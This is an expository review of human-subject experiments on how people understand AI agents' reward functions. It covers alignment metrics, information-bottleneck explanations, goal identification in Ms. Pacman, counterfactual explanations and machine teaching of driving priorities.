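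In the MIT doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four metrics for reward alignment, which is how closely a human's reward function matches an agent's. The metrics can measure either how well a person has understood an agent's reward function or how well an agent has learned a person's. In the second case, the agent is compared against the person's reward function, which usually nobody can write down, so the metrics are designed to work without direct access to it.

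Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, define two of these metrics. For *feature ranking*, a person only has to put the features in order of importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that her order shares with the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. With four features and one pair in the wrong order, this is 5/7, or 0.71. For *best demonstration*, she only has to provide a path. The experimenters need a reward function to score that path, and they must be able to calculate both the best path and the worst one, because the new formula divides by the difference between them:

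score = 1 − (reward of best path − reward of person's path) / (reward of best path − reward of worst path)

The person who chooses route B now scores 0, and negative rewards no longer cause trouble.

To validate the four metrics, Sanneman ran an experiment with people and then a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. The analysis found two, which Sanneman called feature alignment (how similar the human's features and weights are to the agent's) and policy alignment (how similar the resulting behaviours are). Sanneman and Shah (2023) published this work as a journal article, *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*. The policy metrics were less closely tied to their underlying quantity than the feature metrics were. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because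 people have to take the extra step of turning a reward function into a plan.

The factor analysis supports the distinction between knowing an agent's values and working out its actions, since the scores appeared to measure two different things. It cannot show that someone who scores well on either measure could predict what a real agent will do next. Demonstrating the best path is also slightly different from predicting the agent's path, because an agent may plan badly or have learned an imperfect policy.

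### Which explanations worked

In the 2022 experiments, reward functions with more features led to higher workload and poorer understanding. Direct information about the reward function helped people understand it whether it had few features or many, and abstractions were the next most effective technique. People who received full or nearly full reward information reported a higher workload. When the reward function was complex, abstractions reduced workload and people rated them more favourably.

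Part of Sanneman and Shah's original prediction was that displays of behaviour would become more effective than descriptions of the weights as domains grew more complex. These results go against that, at least when the complexity came from the number of features, since the two most effective approaches were both descriptions.

This is evidence that people learn more about a reward function from being told about it than from working it out from selected behaviour. However, the tests may have contributed to the result, because people who have just seen a list of weights can copy the answer when asked to rank them, while people who have seen two paths have to infer it. Tests of behaviour are fairer to demonstrations. A combined score that weights both kinds of test equally, like the one in the proposal, can hide a large difference between their results.

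Sanneman's thesis extends the comparison to people who had to perform several tasks at once and to teams with different numbers of agents. Across these experiments, giving people complete information about the reward function again increased their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the domain, the situation and the user. People also rated scenarios better when more agents shared the work. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones.

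### How much detail people can use

The designers of the 2022 experiments had to write the abstractions by hand. Sanneman and colleagues wanted a way to generate them automatically and to control how much they revealed. They used the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for compressing information while keeping the parts that are useful for a particular purpose. It groups the features of a reward function so as to maximise:

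information about the reward − penalty × information about the features

A designer who sets a higher penalty gets fewer, coarser groups. The explanation's *complexity* is the amount of information about the features that the grouping keeps, measured in bits. One group containing everything has a complexity of 0 bits, and four groups of equal size have 2 bits. *Distortion* is the average squared error of the best possible predictions of the reward from the groups.

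Two explanations with the same complexity can differ greatly in distortion. For example, an explanation might sort four squares, two worth 1 and two worth −1, into two equal groups, which gives it a complexity of 1 bit. If it puts the two good squares in one group and the two bad squares in the other, a reader can predict every reward exactly, so the distortion is 0. If each group contains one good square and one bad square, the reader's best guess is 0 for every square, so the distortion is 1 and the explanation doesn't help the reader predict the rewards.

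Sanneman and colleagues used this fact to vary complexity and distortion separately. In one experiment, participants had to cross a 5-by-5 grid and collect as much reward as possible. Rewards declined steadily with distance from the best square in one version of the grid and were random in the other. The explanations were heat maps that divided the grid into one to eight regions. Some heat maps grouped squares by reward, while others grouped them by row or column, which made them just as detailed but less informative.

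In the other experiment, a sample's reward depended on how much blue was in its colour, and participants had to plan a path that collected the most valuable samples. Some explanations grouped colours by their red content, which gave people no useful information about the reward.

Sanneman and colleagues recruited participants online and analysed data from 45 in each experiment, after removing six from the first and two from the second for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. Each participant saw two reward functions, one smooth and one irregular. After seeing each one, they completed the feature-ranking and best-demonstration tests and the NASA Task Load Index, a standard six-question workload questionnaire. The table shows how closely the scores followed the properties of the explanations.

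| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, irregular | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Participants who received more distorted explanations understood less, especially on the grid. The evidence linking complexity to workload is weaker, since only one of the four correlations is significant. The link becomes significant in both experiments when a statistical model combines the two reward functions and accounts for some people reporting higher workloads than others. In that model, each extra bit of complexity adds about 34 points to the workload score on the grid and 39 points with colours.

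The task itself had a larger effect. For an explanation with no information, the model gives a workload of about 80 on the grid and 156 with colours. A person on the grid could therefore read an explanation with four equal regions and still report less workload than someone in the colour experiment with a blank one.

The correlation of −0.97 is unusually strong for data from 45 individuals. People differ in attention and skill, which would have weakened the correlation if the test had demanded much of either. Participants probably read the ranking straight off the heat map, so their scores depended mostly on what the map showed.

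The scores on this test are also hard to interpret. Even for an explanation with no distortion, the model predicts a feature-ranking score of only 0.35 on the grid, while someone who put four features in random order would average about 0.37 under the same formula. Scores fell well below this level when distortion was high. Participants may have left squares tied, or missing comparisons may have lowered the scores. The correlations show that better explanations led to better answers, but a score of 0.35 does not show that people understood the ranking well.

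The results for best demonstration are clearer. On the grid, the model predicts a score of 1.02 for an explanation with no distortion, in effect a perfect path. For colours it predicts 0.73, and the score there did not reliably depend on distortion. Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons. Some participants found the best path by luck even when the explanation was useless. Also, the heat map appeared on the task grid itself in the first experiment, whereas in the colour experiment participants had to look up each colour's value on a separate chart and apply it to the grid.

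The comparison is not controlled, because the tasks and participants differed, but the second reason is plausible. If it is correct, telling people a reward function helps them plan when the information is already where they need it, and helps much less when they have to translate it.

Sanneman and colleagues suggest that designers decide how much workload is acceptable, work out how complex an explanation can be within that limit, and then choose the explanation with the least distortion. They caution that workload may not rise steadily with complexity, because an explanation that is too simple could also be hard to use. No participants in the experiments watched an agent instead of reading an explanation, so the results compare good explanations with poor ones, but not with watching the agent's behaviour alone.

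### When a complete statement is not enough

The grid had only 25 squares, and participants could solve the task once they knew what each square was worth. Most reward functions and rules require the reader to work out far more. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the common belief that people can check an autonomous system by reading a formal specification of its behaviour. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a precise language for stating what must be true and when. For example, a rule might require an agent to stay two squares from its opponent until it reaches a flag.

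The 62 participants saw sets of such rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. They had to judge whether each set would keep the agent from harm and allow it to complete its task. On average, they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on valid sets than on invalid ones. They were also overconfident, particularly those with experience in formal methods.

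A specification limits behaviour instead of scoring it as a reward function does, but it poses a similar difficulty for the reader. To discover that the rules are inadequate, she has to think of something the agent could do that obeys every rule and still ends badly. The rules don't indicate where to look, and if she fails to find an example, she may conclude that none exists.

People who work with reward functions have trouble too. In an experiment in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to select reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they saw only the reward functions, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The average rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how well each reward function matched the intended preferences, and to 95% when they saw a visual display as well.

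Three participants made perfect selections from the reward functions alone, and were faster than when they used the score and the visual display. The 65% average therefore includes both people who could work out the consequences of a reward function and people who were more or less guessing. A summary of those consequences helped most participants more than the reward function itself, even though the function was complete and accurate.

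### Naming the feature that a robot has misunderstood

A robot that is learning from a person may need to reveal only the part of its reward function that needs correcting. *Robots That Know What to Ask* tests this idea with a robot arm that carries a coffee cup across a table. The robot should keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and any people nearby.

The robot learns these priorities from demonstrations in which a person guides its arm by hand. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, either the person doesn't care about the laptop or she was concentrating on the cup. The robot can't distinguish these cases, so it looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, and tells her it is unsure how to handle those features.

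Twelve participants each gave demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot move, and after an explanation that named the uncertain feature. The experimenters balanced the order of these conditions across participants. Participants knew all four objectives from the start and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The uncertain feature was the distance to a person in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other.

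The experimenters added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set, trained a new reward function, and measured how much the robot's chosen movements improved or worsened under the true reward function. On a normalised scale, performance rose by 0.021 when people had received explanations, but fell by 0.018 when they had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot. Explanations were significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and the other two did not differ significantly from each other.

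Most of that advantage came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After an explanation, the learning algorithm gave extra weight to the named feature, on the assumption that the person had attended to it. It could not make this assumption in the other conditions. Without the extra weighting, performance after explanations fell by 0.017, about the same as in the other groups. When the experimenters applied the weighting in all three conditions, performance was still best after explanations, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The study therefore shows that explanations help the robot interpret demonstrations better, but not that they make the demonstrations much more informative.

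Participants' own accounts are a better guide to what they had understood. After an explanation, they reported emphasising the uncertain feature in 23 of 24 cases, and in 12 of those they emphasised nothing else. After watching the robot, they emphasised it in only 15 cases and concentrated entirely on other features in the remaining nine. Without guidance, they emphasised it in all but four cases, mostly because they tried to attend to everything. Watching the robot seems to have led some people to misidentify the uncertain feature, which is not surprising, since a single movement is compatible with many reward functions.

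The experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so conditions were more favorable to the explanations than they would be outside the laboratory. Average perceived workload was 25.6 with explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot, but these differences were not significant. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked the explanation appreciated knowing what to concentrate on, while some of those who preferred watching found it easier to correct a movement they had seen.

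## Picking out which reward an agent was trained to pursue

People who have just read a reward function can do well on a value-inference test by copying it, which experimenters can prevent by keeping the function hidden. They train several agents in the same environment, each on a different reward, then show a participant one agent with an explanation and ask her to choose its goal from a list. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) call this *goal identification* in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL means explainable reinforcement learning). Their participants chose correctly about half the time after watching a short video of the agent, and far less often with three other kinds of explanation.

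### What the design tests

The experimenters wrote the reward functions, so they know which answer is right. With four goals on the list, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Towers and colleagues developed the test because most earlier experiments asked people to predict an agent's next action. They argue that an agent tries to maximise its rewards over a whole game, so someone debugging it needs to know its goal as well as its next action.

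The list makes value inference easier because the participant doesn't have to think of possible goals. An explanation helps only if it would have been different for an agent with another goal. If all four agents would turn left at a junction, a participant learns nothing about this agent's goal from being told that it will turn left. The scores also depend on which goals are on the list, because goals that lead to similar behaviour are hard to tell apart however good the explanation is.

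The reward used in training can also be a poor guide to what the agent does. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes one Pacman agent that was trained on the game's unadjusted rewards. It concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, although each was worth less than anything else it could eat. Septon and colleagues therefore studied each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games before deciding what it preferred. Towers and colleagues treated the training reward as the correct answer, but acknowledge that their agents sometimes made poor moves for that goal. A participant who interpreted such a move sensibly could have chosen the wrong goal.

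### Four goals in one maze

In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts chase her. If she eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue for a short time and she can eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four goals:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
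| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The agent earns the most reward under the last reward function by dying as soon as it can. Towers and colleagues included it to test whether people can recognise a goal that no sensible player would have.

The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and the UK, answered four questions with each of four explanations, 16 in all. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The order of the questions and explanations was random, and half the participants finished within about 14 minutes. The last row of the table gives the average results from guessing.

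| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | Participants with at least one of four right | Participants with three or four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | A clip from the agent's training that starts from a similar position | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | A description and chart of the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
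| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| Saliency map | A heat map of the parts of the screen that most affect the next move | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| *Guessing* | | *25%* | *68* | *5* |

Participants did almost exactly as well as guessing with the saliency map, and only slightly better with the next action. The reward forecast did help overall, since 34.9% of 400 answers were correct, which is too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck. However, few people could use it reliably. Only nine participants got three or four questions right with the forecast, compared with 44 with the video.

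Some of the errors were probably due to confusion or haste. Several participants said they had not understood the task or the explanations, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. People who spent longer on the survey tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, but it would be unlikely to arise by chance among 100 people. But even the most successful participant identified only nine of the 16 goals.

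### Which goals participants confused

With the video, participants were most accurate about the agent trained to eat energy pills and ghosts (69.3% correct) and least accurate about the one trained to eat dots (40.5%). For the dot-eating agent, they chose energy pills and ghosts about as often as the right answer. The two are easy to confuse in a short clip because an agent on its way to an energy pill eats the dots in its path. Similarly, an agent that runs towards a ghost could be trying to eat it or trying to be caught. Of the 100 answers about the agent trained to lose a life, 45 were correct, 28 named energy pills and ghosts, and 21 named survival.

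The reward forecast was useful mainly for the goal of losing a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Someone who understood only this about the forecast would always identify that goal and guess among the other three, for an overall score of 50%. Participants scored 34.9% overall, so many of them missed this clue.

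The forecast contained other clues too. It showed about the same small reward at every step for an agent rewarded for survival, and larger rewards at longer intervals for one that eats energy pills and ghosts. In principle, a reader who knew the four reward functions could have told most of the agents apart. So the forecast seems to have failed because people could not connect the chart to the goals.

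Participants who read a description of the next action identified the survival goal 46.5% of the time, but they also chose survival more often than any other answer. Of 400 answers, 144 were survival, 111 were dots, 86 were losing a life, and 59 were energy pills and ghosts. A person who ignored the descriptions and answered in these proportions would be right 36% of the time about the survival agent and 25% of the time overall. Much of the participants' apparent success with the survival agent therefore came from their preference for that answer. Towers and colleagues suggest that participants found it easier to believe that an agent wanted to survive or eat dots than that it wanted to die.

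With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants most often thought that the dot-eating agent and the survival agent were after energy pills and ghosts, that the agent after energy pills and ghosts was trying to survive, and that the agent trying to lose a life was after dots. Towers and colleagues think people consistently match the map to the wrong goal because neural networks rely on different parts of the screen than people would expect for a given goal. The pattern is not very strong. Even in the case they call the clearest, the agent trying to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers named dots and 25 named the next most popular goal.

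A heat map also doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing an object or avoiding it, which a person needs to know to infer its goal. An agent that hunts ghosts and one that flees them both have to know where the ghosts are, so the map may highlight the ghosts for both. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, an earlier study by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, showed 133 people videos of three Pacman agents, with or without saliency heat maps, and asked which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. The maps did not significantly improve the answers. They seemed to help people notice what an agent was attending to, such as Pacman's own position, but well-chosen clips of behaviour were more useful for identifying its goal.

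### The missing comparison with behaviour

Towers and colleagues did not include a group that watched the agents without an explanation, so their results cannot show whether any of the explanations helps more than watching alone. Their most successful explanation was a clip of what the agent had done from a similar position, and participants had to work out the reason themselves. None of the other three explanations showed the agent moving.

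According to Towers and colleagues, people did better with the video and the forecast because these describe the agent's future, whereas the saliency map and the next action concern a single move. But people did far better with the video than with the forecast, and they may learn more about a goal from watching several moves than from reading about one move or interpreting an unfamiliar chart. Experimenters could test this by showing one group a clip of what the agent did next from the position in the question, and another group the same clip with the reward forecast beside it. If the second group did better, the forecast would have helped beyond what the clip showed.

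Several earlier experiments did include such a comparison. In Septon and colleagues' experiment, some participants watched short videos of an agent, while others saw still images from the middle of those videos with reward decomposition bars (the agent's expected reward, split by source). Participants had to say which of two rewards the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent. The agents either played Pacman or drove a car on a highway, where they earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right. After exclusions, 159 participants remained for Pacman and 127 for the highway.

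The bars improved people's answers in both environments, even though participants who saw them did not see the videos. One of the driving agents received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Among participants who watched videos, 18% or 26% recognised that speed was its higher priority, depending on how the experimenters had chosen the clips. With bars, 44% or 55% did. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so the videos seem to have misled people. A fast driver has to change lanes to overtake, so viewers may have thought that changing lanes was the agent's main goal.

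This is good evidence that an explanation can help more than watching the agent, but the bars nearly showed participants the answer. Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In Pacman, they also used the agents' Q-values to determine the correct preferences, and the bars showed participants a sample of those values.

### Showing what the agent could have done instead

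*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested a video explanation. At selected moments, the video shows the path the agent's car took alongside the path it would have taken if it had started with its second-best action and then driven as usual for a few steps. Participants can compare the two outcomes to work out what the agent gained by its choice. In the two-route example, they would watch the agent save four minutes on route A while a second figure collects two gold bars on route B.

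Three agents drove on the same kind of highway, with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right. Participants watched each agent in four situations and said which of two rewards it cared about more. The first experiment had 147 participants, 115 of whom were included in the analysis. Each saw summaries of behaviour alone, the alternative outcomes, reward decomposition bars, or the bars and outcomes together. In the second, each of 50 participants (49 in the analysis) used all three explanations, one per agent. The table shows the average proportion of correct answers.

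| What participants saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of behaviour alone | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Bars and alternative outcomes | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than the summaries alone (p = 0.002) and than either explanation by itself (p < 0.001 in both experiments). Amitai and colleagues do not report a test of either single explanation against the summaries, so only the combination is clearly better than the summaries alone. In the second experiment, participants always used the combination last, so practice with the other two may have helped them, but the first experiment did not have this problem and its results were nearly the same.

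It is unclear how well participants would have done by guessing. Amitai and colleagues say that each explanation alone led to better-than-random answers. This would be true if participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in the earlier highway experiment, because chance would then be about 0.33. If they had to choose one of two rewards, chance would be 0.50, and only participants who saw the combination beat it. The differences between the groups hold in either case.

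The combination also showed bars for the agent's second-best action, while the bars on their own covered only the action it chose. If an agent's weight on time is 0.4 and it takes route A on the old map, the bars for A show 1.6 from time and nothing from gold, so the agent seems to care only about time. The bars for route B show 1.2 from gold. A person who knows that the 1.2 comes from two gold bars and the 1.6 from four minutes can calculate that the agent values a gold bar at 0.6 and a minute at 0.4. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the additional bars rather than the video of the alternative path.

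### Changing the situation instead of the action

An explanation can also show how the situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently. For example, if Pacman takes a detour to a pill, the agent could be avoiding a ghost, or it could have failed to find the shortest path. If it would go straight to the pill with the ghost removed, the ghost was the reason. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to produce altered game images of this kind, known as counterfactuals.

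The study compared three Pacman agents. One was trained on the game's normal score, which made blue ghosts the most valuable target. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills (also called energy pills), and the third received a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five images from each agent's games, with the action it took in each. The control group saw nothing else. The other two groups could move a slider below each image to turn it into a counterfactual, which was made by the new method for one group and an older method for the other. Participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong ones, but they could also choose Pacman without penalty.

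Out of three points, the control group averaged 0.8, the group with older counterfactuals 1.18, and the group with new ones 1.65. Naming one object other than Pacman at random for each agent would average 0.6. The group with new counterfactuals scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw behaviour alone (p = 0.001), and the group with older ones (p = 0.038). However, the control group saw a rather limited sample of behaviour, since five still images with captions show less of an agent's strategy than a video does.

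The exclusions may also have biased the comparison in favor of the counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and removed those who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually quickly. This left all 30 in the control group but only 23 in the group with the new counterfactuals. The control group had no counterfactuals to look at, so nobody could be removed from it for ignoring them, and inattentive people were more likely to remain.

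The counterfactuals were also often wrong. When the experimenters gave the images to the Pacman agents, the agents took the predicted action in only 46% to 59% of cases for the new images and 20% to 28% for the older ones. The images may have helped people anyway, because altering a ghost draws attention to it even if the agent would not have reacted as the caption claimed. People could then name the right object but would have a false idea of what the agent does in the altered situation.

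### Using knowledge of the goal

In a second task, Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two agents they would choose to score more points and which to survive longer. The groups did equally well, even though some had identified more of the agents' goals.

Knowing the agents' goals was not enough to pick the higher-scoring one, because participants also had to know how each strategy works out in the game. The agent rewarded for survival lasted about 6,490 steps and averaged 944 points, while the agent that went after blue ghosts lasted only 708 steps and averaged 2,036 points. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more, so a participant could understand that the first agent was avoiding ghosts and still choose it to win.

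*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) tested whether people could predict agents' actions and understand their preferences. The agents moved around a five-by-five grid and tried to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. One agent preferred routes with low penalties even if they took longer, and the other preferred to finish quickly whatever the penalties. The difference was clearest at a wall, which the first agent walked around and the second chopped down.

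RACCER produces counterfactuals that the agent could reach in a few likely moves, while GANterfactual-RL makes the smallest change it can to the picture. Of 153 people recruited, 121 remained after attention checks, and each saw counterfactuals from only one method. For each agent, participants studied ten situations with explanations, then predicted its action in ten others without them. Participants who saw RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185).

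Afterwards, participants chose which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals chose correctly 53.17% of the time, and the others 58.62%. The difference was not significant, and guessing between the two agents would give 50%. Participants could predict most of an agent's moves but could barely tell which agent had which priorities. Many of the moves probably did not depend on those priorities, since both agents would shoot whenever they had a clear line to the dragon.

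Both groups received counterfactual explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have predicted just as well after seeing only the agent's action in the same ten situations. It compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which was at a disadvantage because it was designed for video-game images. When Gajcin and Dusparic checked the counterfactuals on the grid, the agent took the stated action in only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's, compared with all of RACCER's. RACCER's advantage of five percentage points is small given how much more accurate its explanations were.

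### What people thought they understood

In most of these experiments, participants also rated the explanations or their own confidence, and these ratings often did not match the scores. Towers and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in every answer and, after each set of questions, how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. In the table, a confident answer is one that the participant rated "confident" or "very confident".

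| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Confident answers that were correct | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were nearly as satisfied with their understanding when they used the description of the next action as when they used the video, but they were right only about half as often. When they were very confident in an answer based on that description, they were right 20.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The reward forecast had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding. Towers and colleagues think its ratings were low because it was the most technical of the four. A sentence like "the agent will move left"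 is easy to understand, and people may not notice how little they learn from it about the goal.

Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings provide very weak or even misleading evidence that an explanation works. This is fair for three of their four explanations. But with the video, accuracy rose from 31% for answers marked "unconfident" to 60% for those marked "very confident", so people had some sense of when they were right. The video also had the highest ratings, so a designer who relied on ratings would have chosen the best explanation but ranked the other three in the wrong order.

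Participants' opinions in the highway experiments were less helpful for judging which explanations worked. In the second experiment by Amitai and colleagues, 26 of 49 people ranked the combination of bars and alternative outcomes last, although it led to the most correct answers. Alternative outcomes alone led to the fewest correct answers, but 28 people ranked them first. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between explanations in either experiment. Some participants found the combination confusing, and Amitai and colleagues suspect that it overloaded them. Sanneman and Shah similarly found that giving people full reward functions improved their understanding but increased their workload.

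Counterfactual images had a similar effect. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, people who saw the older counterfactuals scored better than the control group but were significantly less satisfied, with ratings of 3.20 and 3.77 respectively on a five-point scale. The new counterfactuals did not increase satisfaction either, and some participants complained that the images had too many visual flaws. In the RACCER study, people rated the explanations that improved their predictions as more useful, detailed and complete, but those explanations did not help them tell the agents' priorities apart.

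Explanations improved value inference in both of the earlier studies by Septon and Huber. These results are more encouraging than Towers and colleagues suggest when they interpret the studies as further evidence that people do badly while feeling confident. As in the newer experiment, though, people's ratings did not reflect how much they had learned.

Recent experiments with other tasks have found the same gap. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people practised a task and were then tested on it. In the test, people who received explanations they could act on had an average error of 2.52 per selection, compared with 2.87 for those who received no explanations and 3.05 for those who received "placebic" ones, which looked like explanations but had no useful content. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session (p = 0.099).

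In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then judged whether its new policy was an improvement. Some saw the new behaviour on the same game board they had commented on, and others saw it on a board that highlighted the differences between the old and new policies. People who saw the same board rated the explanations higher for showing the effect of their feedback, but those who saw the other board ended up with better agents.

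## Teaching an agent's objective through chosen examples of its behaviour

In the highway experiment by Septon and colleagues, two groups watched different clips of the same driving agent, and one group recognised its priority somewhat more often. That difference could be due to chance, but researchers who deliberately choose which behaviour to show have found larger differences. Watching the agent is the usual control condition in these experiments, and its strength depends on what people see the agent do.

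### Choosing driving examples for an imperfect learner

Huang and colleagues wanted to teach people a self-driving car's priorities before they ride in it, by showing them how it drives in a few well-chosen situations. This is a form of machine teaching, which means choosing examples to lead a particular kind of learner to a particular conclusion.

They simulated a car in the middle lane of a three-lane highway with one other car nearby. Its reward function had five features: distance from the other car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal, which was either to merge right or to keep driving forward. By varying the goal and the other car's position and speed, they produced 21,216 situations. An algorithm then chose which ones to show:

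1. It draws a set of candidate weights and treats them all as equally likely.
2. For each situation, it works out the best path under the car's true weights and under each candidate.
3. It predicts how a person who saw the car's actual path would revise her belief in each candidate.
4. It picks the situation that most raises this imagined person's belief in the true weights, then repeats the process with her new beliefs. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no other example would help.

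The prediction in step 3 uses Bayes' rule, with one factor for each example, so the result depends on how the imagined person judges whether a path fits a candidate. An exact learner rejects every candidate for which the path is not the best. In the two-route example, suppose the true weight on time is 0.4 and the only other candidate is 0.9. A trip on the old map rules out neither, because an agent with either weight takes route A. On the new map the agent takes route B, which rules out 0.9, so the algorithm would show that trip and stop. In the driving study, the algorithm also chose a single example for the exact learner, because it had found a situation in which every wrong candidate led to a slightly different path, but a person watching the car is unlikely to notice such small differences.

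Huang and colleagues therefore designed approximate learners, who keep a candidate if its best path is close enough to the one they saw. The distance between two paths could be the difference in their reward, the physical distance between them, or simply whether they follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car. The learner could reject every candidate beyond some distance, or make candidates less likely the further away they are:

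P(path | weights) ∝ exp(−λ × distance between the paths)

The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly belief falls with distance. The two rules give the same result when only the strategy matters, so there were five approximate learners in all.

### What people learned from the car

In the first experiment, 161 people (after exclusions) saw examples chosen for the exact learner or for one of the five approximate learners. For each of six new situations, they then picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues tested prediction because they did not think people could write down the weights.

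People did best with examples chosen for the learner that compares physical distance and rejects distant candidates outright. They scored significantly higher than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues chose this learner for the comparison because it had come first out of five, and the result would miss a threshold adjusted for five comparisons (0.01). Most of the other approximate learners did little better than the exact one. The number of examples made almost no difference (r = 0.03).

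A follow-up tested unselected behaviour by showing 28 people eight random situations. To avoid an unusually good or bad set, the experimenters generated 1,000 random sequences and used one of middling informativeness. The best teaching method scored higher than this baseline, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and the example chosen for the exact learner seemed to do worse than the random ones. In simulations, the random examples had taught the approximate learners very little, so the models seem to have underestimated how much people can learn from ordinary driving.

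Huang and colleagues then noticed that people who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged ahead. These people did worse on merging than people who had seen no merging. A score that counted examples of the right strategy as helpful, and examples of only the opposite strategy as harmful, had a correlation of 0.83 with performance.

The experimenters therefore added examples until every strategy had appeared, and tested the expanded sets on 53 more people. With these additions, the best teaching method beat the random baseline (p = 0.049), but random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct the first result for multiple comparisons. They also report a marginally significant benefit of coverage overall (p = 0.07), but their test statistic implies a p-value of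 about 0.18, so either the statistic or the reported p-value is probably a misprint. A journal version followed in 2019.

People could have scored well on this test without inferring the weights. The six test situations covered all six strategies in which the other car mattered, so people who had seen every strategy had also seen something similar to every test and could have answered from memory. Huang and colleagues suspect that some people learned the car's policy directly, or first guessed its strategy and then chose the most likely path.

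### Measuring an example by what it rules out

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how informative an example is by how many reward functions it eliminates. Their delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for entering mud. If it takes two extra steps to avoid mud, that rules out reward functions in which the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two steps. If it drives through mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps, that rules out those in which the penalty for mud is larger than the penalty for four steps.

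Each comparison between the robot's path and an alternative gives an inequality:

weights × (features of the robot's path − features of the alternative) ≥ 0

Any reward function that satisfies all the inequalities could still be the true one. In the two-route example, seeing the agent take A on the old map rules out weights on time below 1/3, and seeing it take B on the new map rules out weights above 2/3, so a third of the original range is left. With three features, the possible weights form the surface of a sphere, and each inequality cuts part of it away. An example is more informative when it leaves a smaller area.

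The same area can measure how hard it is to predict the robot's behaviour in a situation. If most reward functions would lead the robot along the same path, a person with a rough idea of its priorities will probably predict that path. If only a few would, she needs to know the weights more precisely.

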